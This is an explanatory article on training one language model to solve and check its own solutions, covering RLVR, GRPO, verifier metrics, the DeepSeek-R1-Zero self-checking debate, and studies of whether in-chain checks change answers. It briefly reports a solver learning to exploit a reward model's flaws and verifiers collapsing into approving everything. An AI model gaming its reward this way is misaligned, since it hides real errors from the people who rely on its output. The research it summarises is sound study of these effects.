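# Training one model to both solve problems and verify its own solutions

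## What does it mean for one model to solve and verify?

A language model can write a solution to a problem and can also judge whether a solution is correct. Researchers now train single models to do both with one set of weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). The solver is the model that produces a solution. The verifier judges the solution, and may be a program, a second model or the solver itself. Self-verification means that a model judges its own solution.

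Suppose a model is asked to compute 47 × 36. It splits the multiplication into 40 × 36 = 1,440 and 7 × 36 = 252, but gets the hundreds digit wrong when it adds them and writes 1,592 instead of 1,692. A check could catch this error at several points, and it matters which one a researcher means.

### Where the check happens

The model might catch the slip before it answers, adding 1,440 and 252 again and giving 1,692 as its final answer. This is in-chain checking, which the model does unprompted during the reasoning before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an example. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "wait" three times and goes back to the original equation. An in-chain check produces no verdict to grade, so it affects the score only if it changes the final answer.

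Alternatively, the model gives the answer 1,592, and someone pastes the question and the finished solution into a new prompt and asks the model whether the solution is correct. The verdict is then a separate output, so researchers can count how often it is wrong. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) collects such verdicts during training. A fixed template combines each problem with the solution the model has just written. The model then writes a critique and a score, and a program compares that score with the solution's actual score.

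In both of these arrangements, a program can still set the training reward because it has the reference answer, 1,692. Training can also drop the program and use the model's own verdict as the reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists earlier work that did this. In one project, the model judged and ranked its own responses, and the best and worst became training examples. Another used the majority answer among many attempts as the label. Errors do more harm here, because if the model approves the wrong answer 1,592, training makes that answer more likely. In the worst case, the model learns to approve nearly everything, which is called always-yes collapse.

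### How the training works

Most training in this field uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. Until then, the usual method was to score each output with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a short program. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number, compares it with the reference answer, and returns a fixed reward for a match (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the working, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel still gets the full reward.

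A reward still has to become a change in the weights. The commonest recipe is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It runs as follows:

1. Take one question and sample a group of solutions from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, *DeepSeek-R1* 16.
2. Score every solution in the group.
3. Work out each solution's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
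4. Adjust the weights so that the words in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the words in solutions with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the incentive to move far in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

The advantage of solution *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

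A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model tries 47 × 36 eight times and gets it right six times, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct solution an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so each failure has more weight in the update than each success. With two right and six wrong, the sizes swap and each success has more weight. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds whether the solutions are all right or all wrong. *VERPO* (2026) subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in such a group are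 still zero.

GRPO is attractive mostly because it avoids training a second model. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value model alongside the solver to estimate how much reward to expect, and that model is typically about as large as the solver. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the estimate instead.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same setup can train a model to judge solutions. The question becomes "Is 1,592 the correct answer to 47 × 36?" The reference answer becomes "incorrect", which the program already established when it marked the solution. The model earns the reward if its verdict matches. Every solution the model writes while practising solving therefore also provides a labelled verification exercise.

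One problem with verdicts is that they are easier to guess than solutions, since there are only two. A blind guess at 47 × 36 is almost never right, but a blind guess at "correct or incorrect" is right half the time, and a model that always picks the more common label is right more often than that. Chen and colleagues note that a model's solutions tend to be mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, so they build every verification batch from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

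### When checking is easier than solving

The case for training a verifier rests partly on the idea that checking a solution takes less work than finding one. This is clearly true for some problems. Finding a root of x³ + 2x = 135 takes trial and error or a formula that few people remember, but checking x = 5 only requires computing 125 + 10 = 135. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an example where the gap is enormous, in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks someone else to recover them from the product. A computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second, but nobody can find the pair in practice.

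Checking an answer to 47 × 36 saves much less work. The obvious way to check 1,592 is to multiply again, which makes the verifier a second solver. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* makes the same point with the sum of two 900-digit numbers. Partial tests are faster but let some wrong answers through. For example, the digits of any multiple of 36 must add up to a multiple of 9, which rules out 1,592 because its digits add up to 17. But 1,962, which is the right answer with two digits swapped, passes this test.

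In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line between tasks. The known ways of solving large Sudoku grids or 3SAT problems (find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions) take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, while checking a proposed solution is quick. They write that matrix multiplication offers no such shortcut, which is slightly too strong. Multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results takes far less computation than redoing the product, and catches most errors after a few repeats, though a language model that reasons in prose may not do this. For questions of fact, checking an answer is about as hard as giving one, because both take the same knowledge.

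How easily an answer can be checked also depends on what the question asks for. The problem in the *DeepSeek-R1* example asks for the sum of an equation's real solutions. Substitution can confirm each solution but not the sum, and a solver that has missed a root will still find that all the others satisfy the equation. For some tasks, checking is harder than solving. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei notes. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. The common intuition that checking is easy is probably due in part to the examples people think of, which are problems they like to set because the answers are easy to check.

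Wei also observes that an answer key makes checking trivial for almost any competition problem. In RLVR, only the checking program has the key. The model acting as verifier has to work without it, both during training and afterwards, so it must find whatever shortcut the problem allows or solve the problem again.

### How to measure a verifier

Four quantities describe a verifier that says yes or no.

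- The true acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions that it accepts.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are in fact correct.
- Verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues introduced in a study of 37 models, is precision minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier.

If the solver is right with probability p, and the verifier has true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f, then

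precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

verifier gain = precision − p

If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions, then out of 100 solutions 60 are correct and the verifier accepts 54 of them. With a false acceptance rate of 40%, it also accepts 16 of the 40 wrong solutions, so 54 of the 70 accepted solutions, or 77%, are right. With a false acceptance rate of 70%, it accepts 28 wrong solutions, and 54 of 82, or 66%, are right. A verifier that accepts every solution leaves accuracy at 60%.

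| Solver accuracy | True acceptance | False acceptance | Verdicts that are right | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 78% | 77% | 17 points |
| 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% | 66% | 6 points |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 95% | 90% | 40% | 88.5% | 97.7% | 2.7 points |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The last two rows show that when the solver is usually right, the plain accuracy of verdicts can rank a useless verifier above a useful one. If 95% of the solver's solutions are correct, a verifier that approves everything gives the right verdict 95% of the time. A verifier that can tell good solutions from bad scores 88.5%, because it rejects some of the many correct ones.

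Accepting a solution multiplies the odds that it is correct by t/f, so the gain is positive exactly when the verifier accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. A verifier that decides by coin toss or accepts everything has zero gain. The gain also cannot exceed 1 − p, so a small gain with a very strong solver doesn't necessarily mean the verifier is weak.

Verifier gain ignores how many solutions the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts 9% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones has the same precision as one that accepts 90% and 40%, but it throws away 93 solutions in 100 instead of 30. Verifier gain can also overstate the benefit of sampling until the verifier accepts something, which is the use Lu and colleagues have in mind. They found that the gain predicted the measured improvement well with up to ten attempts per problem, but their derivation assumes that the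 solver has some chance of producing a correct solution. If a solver always gets the same 60 problems right and always fails the other 40, discarding the solutions that either verifier rejects leaves a set that is 77% correct. Sampling again doesn't help, because the verifier sooner or later accepts a wrong answer to each of the 40 problems the solver can't solve.

### Why use one model for both, and what could go wrong

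Much of the appeal of using one model is practical. A separate verifier is a second model to train, store and run. *DeepSeekMath* notes that as the solver improves, an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise it, and describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the solver's newer outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and partly because the solver learned to exploit their flaws. When one model does both jobs, it can practise verifying on-policy solutions, meaning those produced by its current version. Liu and colleagues build their method around this, using the same program to mark solutions and verdicts in the same round of training.

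A model that verifies its own solutions may repeat the mistakes it made when solving. A slip, such as adding 1,440 and 252 to get 1,592, probably won't recur in a fresh attempt. But if the model misunderstands "a third fewer than 60" to mean 20 rather than 40 when it solves a problem, it may well read the phrase the same way when it checks, and so accept the wrong answer. Repeated misunderstandings raise the false acceptance rate without changing the true acceptance rate. In the example of the 60% solver, a rise in false acceptance from 40% to 70% cuts the gain from 17 points to 6.

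## Where does self-checking in reasoning models come from?

The best-known case of self-checking during reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in January 2025 alongside DeepSeek-R1. Its developers gave it no worked solutions to imitate and no reward for checking, yet it came to check its work often. Researchers have since debated whether reinforcement learning created this habit or strengthened one the model had already learned from ordinary text, and most of the evidence supports the second view.

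### What DeepSeek reported

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained to predict text. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The DeepSeek team skipped this phase because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. They prompted the model to reason before answering, without telling it how to reason. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format, weighting the two equally.

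Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% before training to 77.9% after it. Responses grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens (words or fragments of words) to thousands.

The report uses "aha moment" for both a sudden rise in how often the model wrote "wait" and the passage about nested square roots, in which a partly trained version of the model interrupts itself and adds, "That's an aha moment I can flag here." The passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The printed lines before the interruption contain no mistake, and in those after it, the model squares both sides of the same equation again. The report leaves out parts of the response, including the end, so readers can't tell whether the model had made an error or whether going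 back helped.

DeepSeek claims that self-reflection, verification and changes of strategy emerged in R1-Zero. An early version of the claim, quoted in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), says that such behaviours "emerge as a result of the model's interaction with the reinforcement learning environment". The revised text says more cautiously that they "appeared to emerge organically", and credits the pretrained model with "substantial potential" for reasoning. An appendix adds that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model (the model as pretraining leaves it) had already seen many examples of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek is therefore claiming that, after pretraining, nobody taught R1-Zero to check its work. The base model could still have checked its work now and then.

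### How a reward for the answer spreads checking

R1-Zero received no reward for checking itself, so any increase in checking had to come through the reward for the final answer. This is possible because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). In the earlier example of eight attempts at 47 × 36, the six correct attempts each had an advantage of about +0.58. Suppose one of those six first wrote 1,592, then added 1,440 and 252 a second time and corrected the total to 1,692. Training makes the whole response more likely, including the words that began the second addition. Without those words, the attempt would have ended with 1,592 and received an advantage well below zero.

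The effect adds up over many attempts. Suppose the model's first total is right 60% of the time, it adds again in 10% of attempts, and adding again fixes half of the wrong totals without spoiling any right ones. Attempts with a second addition are then right 80% of the time, the others 60%, and the mean reward is 0.62. Before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.18 with the check and −0.02 without it, so the check becomes more common. As checking becomes universal, its advantage shrinks towards zero because the mean reward rises towards 0.80.

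Useless checks get a boost too. Another of the six correct attempts might have written 1,692 at first, then added again and got the same answer. The second addition changed nothing, but its tokens get the same +0.58. If a type of check never fixes anything, these boosts cancel out in the long run, because correct attempts that skip the check make skipping it more likely. They rarely cancel exactly in a single update from 8 or 16 attempts, so a useless habit can spread by chance, and a reward for correctness alone does not penalize the extra length.

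Another, more systematic reason is that the model usually has to decide whether to add again before it knows whether the total is wrong, so a habit that helps with wrong totals carries over to right ones. In the example, a model that always adds again would fix 20 totals in 100, fail to fix another 20, and repeat 60 sums that were already right. Training would reward the 80 checks that ended with a right total, even though 60 of them had no effect on the answer.

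Some of the growth in length may have nothing to do with checking. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in it. If one wrong answer has 200 tokens and another has 2,000, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. Responses still grew longer as the reward rose, but they didn't keep growing after progress slowed, as they did with standard GRPO. This suggests that R1-Zero's responses grew longer partly because its reasoning changed and partly as a side effect of the algorithm.

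### Was the change sudden?

DeepSeek counted ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, among them "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Their combined count rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. Unlike the other words, "wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and then appeared in bursts after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reported that accuracy and response length both jumped there. The higher limit could explain at least some of the increase in "wait".

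The gradual rise is also hard to interpret. The list includes "but" and "however", which are common in text that involves no checking. Liu and colleagues also found that on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, R1-Zero's correct responses were on average eight times as long as the base model's. The two measurements cover different responses, but if DeepSeek's figures are totals rather than rates, reflective words may not have become a larger share of the text.

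In a smaller experiment, reported in *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The average response grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first thousand training steps. The words "check" and "verify" became more common gradually over the first 1,800 steps, and some reflection and verification was already present at step 10. The team concluded that there was probably no sudden "aha moment".

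Their main run started from a model that had already been trained to answer requests (instruction tuning), which may explain why the behaviours appeared so early, though the base version had almost the same training curves. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles can't rule out an abrupt change in a model nearly a hundred times larger, but the remaining evidence for such a change is mostly the use of the word "wait".

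*Logic-RL* also gives a reason to be wary of counting words at all. Responses containing "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards than those without it, while responses containing "reevaluate" earned lower ones. The hyphen can't affect the quality of the reasoning, and the unhyphenated form hardly ever occurred. "Verify" was associated with higher rewards and "recheck" with lower ones. *Logic-RL* suggests this is probably because the model wrote "recheck" when it was unsure. If so, the word marks hard cases and is little evidence of whether checking them again helps.

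### Checking before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning of this kind works on responses that the model already produces at least occasionally, so the account above requires the base model to do some self-checking already. Early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero mostly used Qwen models, whose base versions were known to write things like "let me double-check", so they didn't show whether DeepSeek's own base model did the same.

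Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt and found a fair amount of self-reflection. In one response about Pascal's triangle, the model writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gives the correct formula for the number of entries. In another, it proposes to check for an error and review the problem's conditions. A third contains "Aha!", but the model uses it to introduce a new idea rather than to check its work.

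To avoid counting cases like that, the researchers combined a list of phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" with the judgement of a second model, GPT-4o-mini. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false alarms. They counted a question if at least one of eight responses to it showed reflection. This lenient measure can establish that the behaviour existed before reinforcement learning, but it is less informative about how common the behaviour was. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model on the same questions.

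*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, from Essential AI, tests 40 snapshots of the open OLMo-2 models (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters) taken at various points in pretraining. The researchers gave each snapshot a question, some reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and then the word "Wait,". They used six sets of questions covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, which makes 240 pairings of snapshot and question set. The snapshot recovered from the error at least once in 231 pairings when the faulty reasoning came from elsewhere, and in 154 when the reasoning was the model's own.

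Those totals are weaker evidence than they sound, because one success is enough for a pairing to count and one of the sets has over 9,000 questions. The study also counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the text never mentions an error, so it includes second attempts that just happen to succeed.

When models were correcting errors from other sources, their accuracy rose with pretraining compute (an average correlation of 0.76 with its logarithm), and most of the gain came in responses that explicitly said something was wrong. When the errors were their own, the models also became more likely to point out a mistake with more pretraining, but the correlation between compute and accuracy was weaker, ranging from 0.09 on trivia to 0.69 on one of the coding sets. The test on their own errors was deliberately hard, because it used only questions that every snapshot of a given size had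 already failed.

The researchers also supplied the "Wait," themselves. In a trial on school mathematics without it, the models still recovered from planted errors more often as pretraining went on, but including the word raised accuracy considerably. Pretraining seems to give a model some ability to recover once something interrupts its reasoning, but in-chain checking also requires the model to interrupt its own reasoning.

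### Why Qwen learned to check and Llama didn't

If reinforcement learning strengthens existing habits, two models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

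Both models started out poor at the game. After 250 steps of the same training, with PPO in place of GRPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the responses:

- verification, or checking a result against what the problem requires
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target.

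Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama-3.1-70B also showed the behaviours less often than the small Qwen model, despite having over twenty times as many parameters, so size alone didn't account for the difference.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested whether these habits caused the gap by changing Llama's habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours. They then primed Llama, as they call it, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. Later they tried a more general version with rewritten web pages about mathematics.

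| What Llama-3.2-3B saw before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Examples with empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Examples showing all four behaviours | Level with Qwen or better |
| The same behaviours, but only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
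| 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics with few of them | Limited improvement |

The placeholder result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Llama only needed training to write longer responses. The empty placeholder reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

The wrong-answer result surprised the researchers, but it fits the account of how rewards spread checking. The reward in the later phase already separates right answers from wrong ones, so the examples only have to supply a habit of checking for it to reinforce. Gandhi and colleagues tested examples with wrong final answers, not examples filled with faulty checks, so their result doesn't show that the quality of the checks is unimportant. A failed attempt at Countdown can still consist of correct checks, such as noting that one combination makes 31, another makes 35, and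 neither equals the target of 32.

When the examples showed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made Llama check and backtrack more, but set subgoals and work backwards less. But setting subgoals and working backwards each persisted when the examples paired them only with backtracking. Whether a behaviour lasts seems to depend partly on which other behaviours the model can use instead.

The web-page experiment gives the most direct evidence on which pretraining data produce checking. The researchers had a larger Qwen model classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there. People who publish mathematics mostly leave out their false starts. The larger Qwen model then rewrote selected documents as a question, a train of thought and an answer. For the enriched set, the researchers told it to make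 sure these behaviours appeared. Llama was therefore learning partly from Qwen's writing, and some of the benefit may have come from how Qwen writes out a train of thought.

Mathematical content in the training data also matters. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, and reinforcement learning alone raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to only 6.8%. After further pretraining on mathematical web pages and on questions joined to their solutions, it reached 20.7%. This is consistent with the Countdown results, because Countdown needs little beyond arithmetic, while competition problems require mathematical knowledge as well as checking.

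*First Try Matters* (2025) reports a related effect in supervised fine-tuning. Its six training sets had the same number of tokens but ranged from one to six reflections per example. Models trained on more reflections scored higher and wrote longer responses, but this doesn't show whether the checks themselves changed any answers.

### What "emergence" gets right

These findings are evidence against the idea that R1-Zero suddenly discovered checking, but they are consistent with much of DeepSeek's claim. DeepSeek didn't reward R1-Zero for checking or show it how to check after pretraining, and R1-Zero still ended up reflecting more often than its base model.

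Making a rare behaviour common can also change what a model is able to do. Suppose that catching a mistake takes three moves: doubting a result, finding the error and starting again another way. If the model makes each move 5% of the time when it's called for, and the chances are independent, it completes all three once in 8,000 opportunities. At 50% each, it does so once in 8, even though it could already make each move before. The individual moves could become more common at a steady rate, and the full sequence would still seem to appear late and suddenly.

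The behaviour can also change form. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. A count of checking words would show this as less checking. It may be closer to what "organising" a behaviour means, since the model still searched for the answer without writing out the commentary.

It is still unclear how rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to strengthen it. Llama trained for only 250 steps, while R1-Zero trained for over 10,000, and a longer run might have strengthened the few useful checks that Llama wrote. A thousand examples from Claude taught Llama to check its work with much less training than a longer run, even though some of Claude's answers were wrong.

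## Do checks inside the reasoning change the answer?

R1-Zero checked its work more often as it became more accurate, but this doesn't show that the checks made it more accurate. Researchers have tested for an effect in three ways. Some compare the first answer a model reaches in its reasoning with its final answer. Others alter or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. A few look for the parts of the network that do the checking and switch them off.

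A check can correct an answer, as when redoing the addition changes the total for 47 × 36 from 1,592 to 1,692, or it can only confirm the answer the model already had. Most of the checks researchers have counted only confirm the answer, and some researchers have concluded that these checks are mostly for show.

### Comparing the first answer with the final one

*First Try Matters* analyses eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The researchers collected 3,427 responses from each model to five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model read the reasoning and recorded every line that gave an answer to the question or came within a trivial step of one. A program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong. Human reviewers agreed with about 94% of the extractions in a sample of 426.

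The study defines a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. Over 90% of reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%. The models generated between 17% and 48% of their tokens after the first candidate, and this raised their average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

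The 2% figure makes the checks look less useful than they may be, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right at the first try, checks every answer five times, and fixes 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Only 5 of its 500 reflections, or 1%, are corrective, but it has halved its errors. Something similar happened with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets:

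| Qwen3-8B on | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors removed | Tokens spent after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 26% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 23% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 34% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 31% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 48% |

Some of the MATH-500 gain may come from extraction mistakes, since a correct first answer that was misread can look like an error the model later fixed. So few first answers were wrong that a handful of misreadings would noticeably change the measured gain.

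The breakdown by benchmark gives little sign that the small average hides a large benefit on hard problems. On AIME 2024, whose problems the researchers consider the hardest, the change across the eight models ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1. On OlympiadBench, every model gained between 3.4 and 8.6 points.

Confirming reflections also include two different outcomes. A good check should confirm a right answer, but if it repeats a wrong one, it has failed. A better measure is how often a wrong candidate leads to a right one. *First Try Matters* reports a rate of only about 4% to 6% per reflection for versions of Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning. This is stronger evidence of weak checking than the 2% figure, though it covers only two small models.

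### Checks before the first answer

The method leaves out everything before the first candidate answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before its first candidate and 3,700 after, so any corrections in the first three-quarters of the text show up only as a better first answer.

*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) describes a correction of this kind in a problem about two buckets connected by a rope over a pulley. The model gets a sign wrong partway through, notices the mistake, and reaches the correct final speed of 4.43 m/s. Comparing first and final answers would miss this correction.

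One example can't show how common this is. Small models can sometimes find early errors when asked. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers planted a single error in arithmetic and equation-solving steps and asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct to find the earliest wrong step. It sometimes identified the exact step, but it was prompted to search for the error rather than checking steps during its own reasoning.

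### Training with more checks and stopping early

Models fine-tuned on more reflections scored higher, and *First Try Matters* traces most of this gain to better first answers. To build the training sets, the researchers cut long responses off at each of the first six candidate answers, then had the original model finish each one. With responses from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. First answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later reflections for 0.3. With responses from DeepSeek-R1, the split was 2.65 and 1.15.

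The researchers suggest that extra reflections show the model several ways to solve each problem. Alternatively, the model may learn to check more before it commits to a first answer, but the number of tokens before the first answer stayed about the same across the training sets, which counts somewhat against this.

They also varied the share of training examples that contained a correction, from none to all. This had no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often the models fixed a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern to the first experiment. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the gain from later reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

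If later checks do so little, a model could stop sooner. The researchers trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer. This cut token use by 30% but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. When they added a classifier that let some questions run to a third candidate, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and token use by 24.5%. On AIME 2024, stopping at the first candidate lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, far more than the 0.4 points that the later checks had added. The detector probably sometimes stopped the model before it had a real answer.

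Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, looked at why models keep checking after they reach an answer. They had several reasoning models guess the answers to questions immediately, without reasoning. When a model's first guess was further from the answer it later reached by reasoning, its reasoning was 21% to 43% longer. This suggests that a conflict with the first guess can trigger another check, even if the reasoning contains no mistake.

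In one experiment, researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses, had reached an answer. The model could still see its own reasoning, but what it wrote afterwards was 31% to 53% shorter. Its accuracy fell by about half a point on two letter-counting tests, rose by 2.1 points on logic questions, and rose by 3.4 points on AIME 2024, though that last gain is only one problem out of 30. Much of this model's late checking therefore seems to have been unnecessary, at least on these tasks.

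### Do changes of approach help?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for places anywhere in the reasoning where a model abandons one strategy for another. Their definition is narrower than checking, since redoing a sum in the same way wouldn't count. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with GRPO and tested snapshots from every 50 training steps. This produced over a million responses to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained a change of strategy.

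Such changes appeared in about 6% of responses. Combining all three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.6% of responses with a change and 16.4% of those without one. This comparison is misleading, because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. The results for each task are more informative:

| Model and task | Right without a change | Right with a change |
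|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 66% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 10% | 20% |

The crossword difference was not statistically reliable once the researchers compared responses to the same clue. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, but that result is hard to use because their text gives its rate of changes as no more than 0.25%, while a table gives nearly 5%.

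The mathematics results don't show that changing approach lowers accuracy, because a model is more likely to change course when the problem is hard or its attempt is going badly. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the accuracy gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 points to 8. That comparison still can't account for how badly an attempt was going before the change. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports no measurable gain from apparent moments of insight in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images.

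d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then forced a reconsideration by running Qwen2.5-1.5B again with an added instruction that begins "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. These are each about 23% of the answers that could have changed in that direction. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A solver that began at 80% and had the same two rates would fall to 66%, though a stronger solver would probably spoil fewer right answers.

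### Altering a step to see whether the model uses it

A model can write a correct check and then ignore it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* by altering the reasoning one sentence at a time. They changed any numbers in the sentence by up to 3, or deleted the sentence if it had none. They then cut the reasoning off at that point, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability that the model gave its original answer.

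They ran this test with the earlier steps intact, and again with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × (|P(intact, intact) − P(intact, altered)| + |P(altered, intact) − P(altered, altered)|)

P is the probability of the original answer. In each bracket, the first word describes the earlier steps and the second describes the step under test.

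Suppose a model works out that 47 × 36 = 1,692, then checks the result by adding 1,440 and 252 a second time. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the check may have no effect, because the model can use its first total. If the earlier steps are altered, the check may be the only place where 1,692 appears. Suppose the model then gives 1,692 a probability of 0.7 when the check is intact and 0.1 when it is altered. The score averages the effects in the two cases, ½ × (0 + 0.6) = 0.3. If the model ignores the check, the score is zero. Zhao and colleagues call steps with scores near zero decorative.

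In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. A later revision of the paper adds open models from 2026, and low scores are still common in them. On MATH problems, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 (roughly a trillion parameters), and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, so the result isn't specific to checking.

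In one of the paper's examples, the model is solving a geometry problem and finds that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait", works out the value to more decimal places, and rounds it to 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

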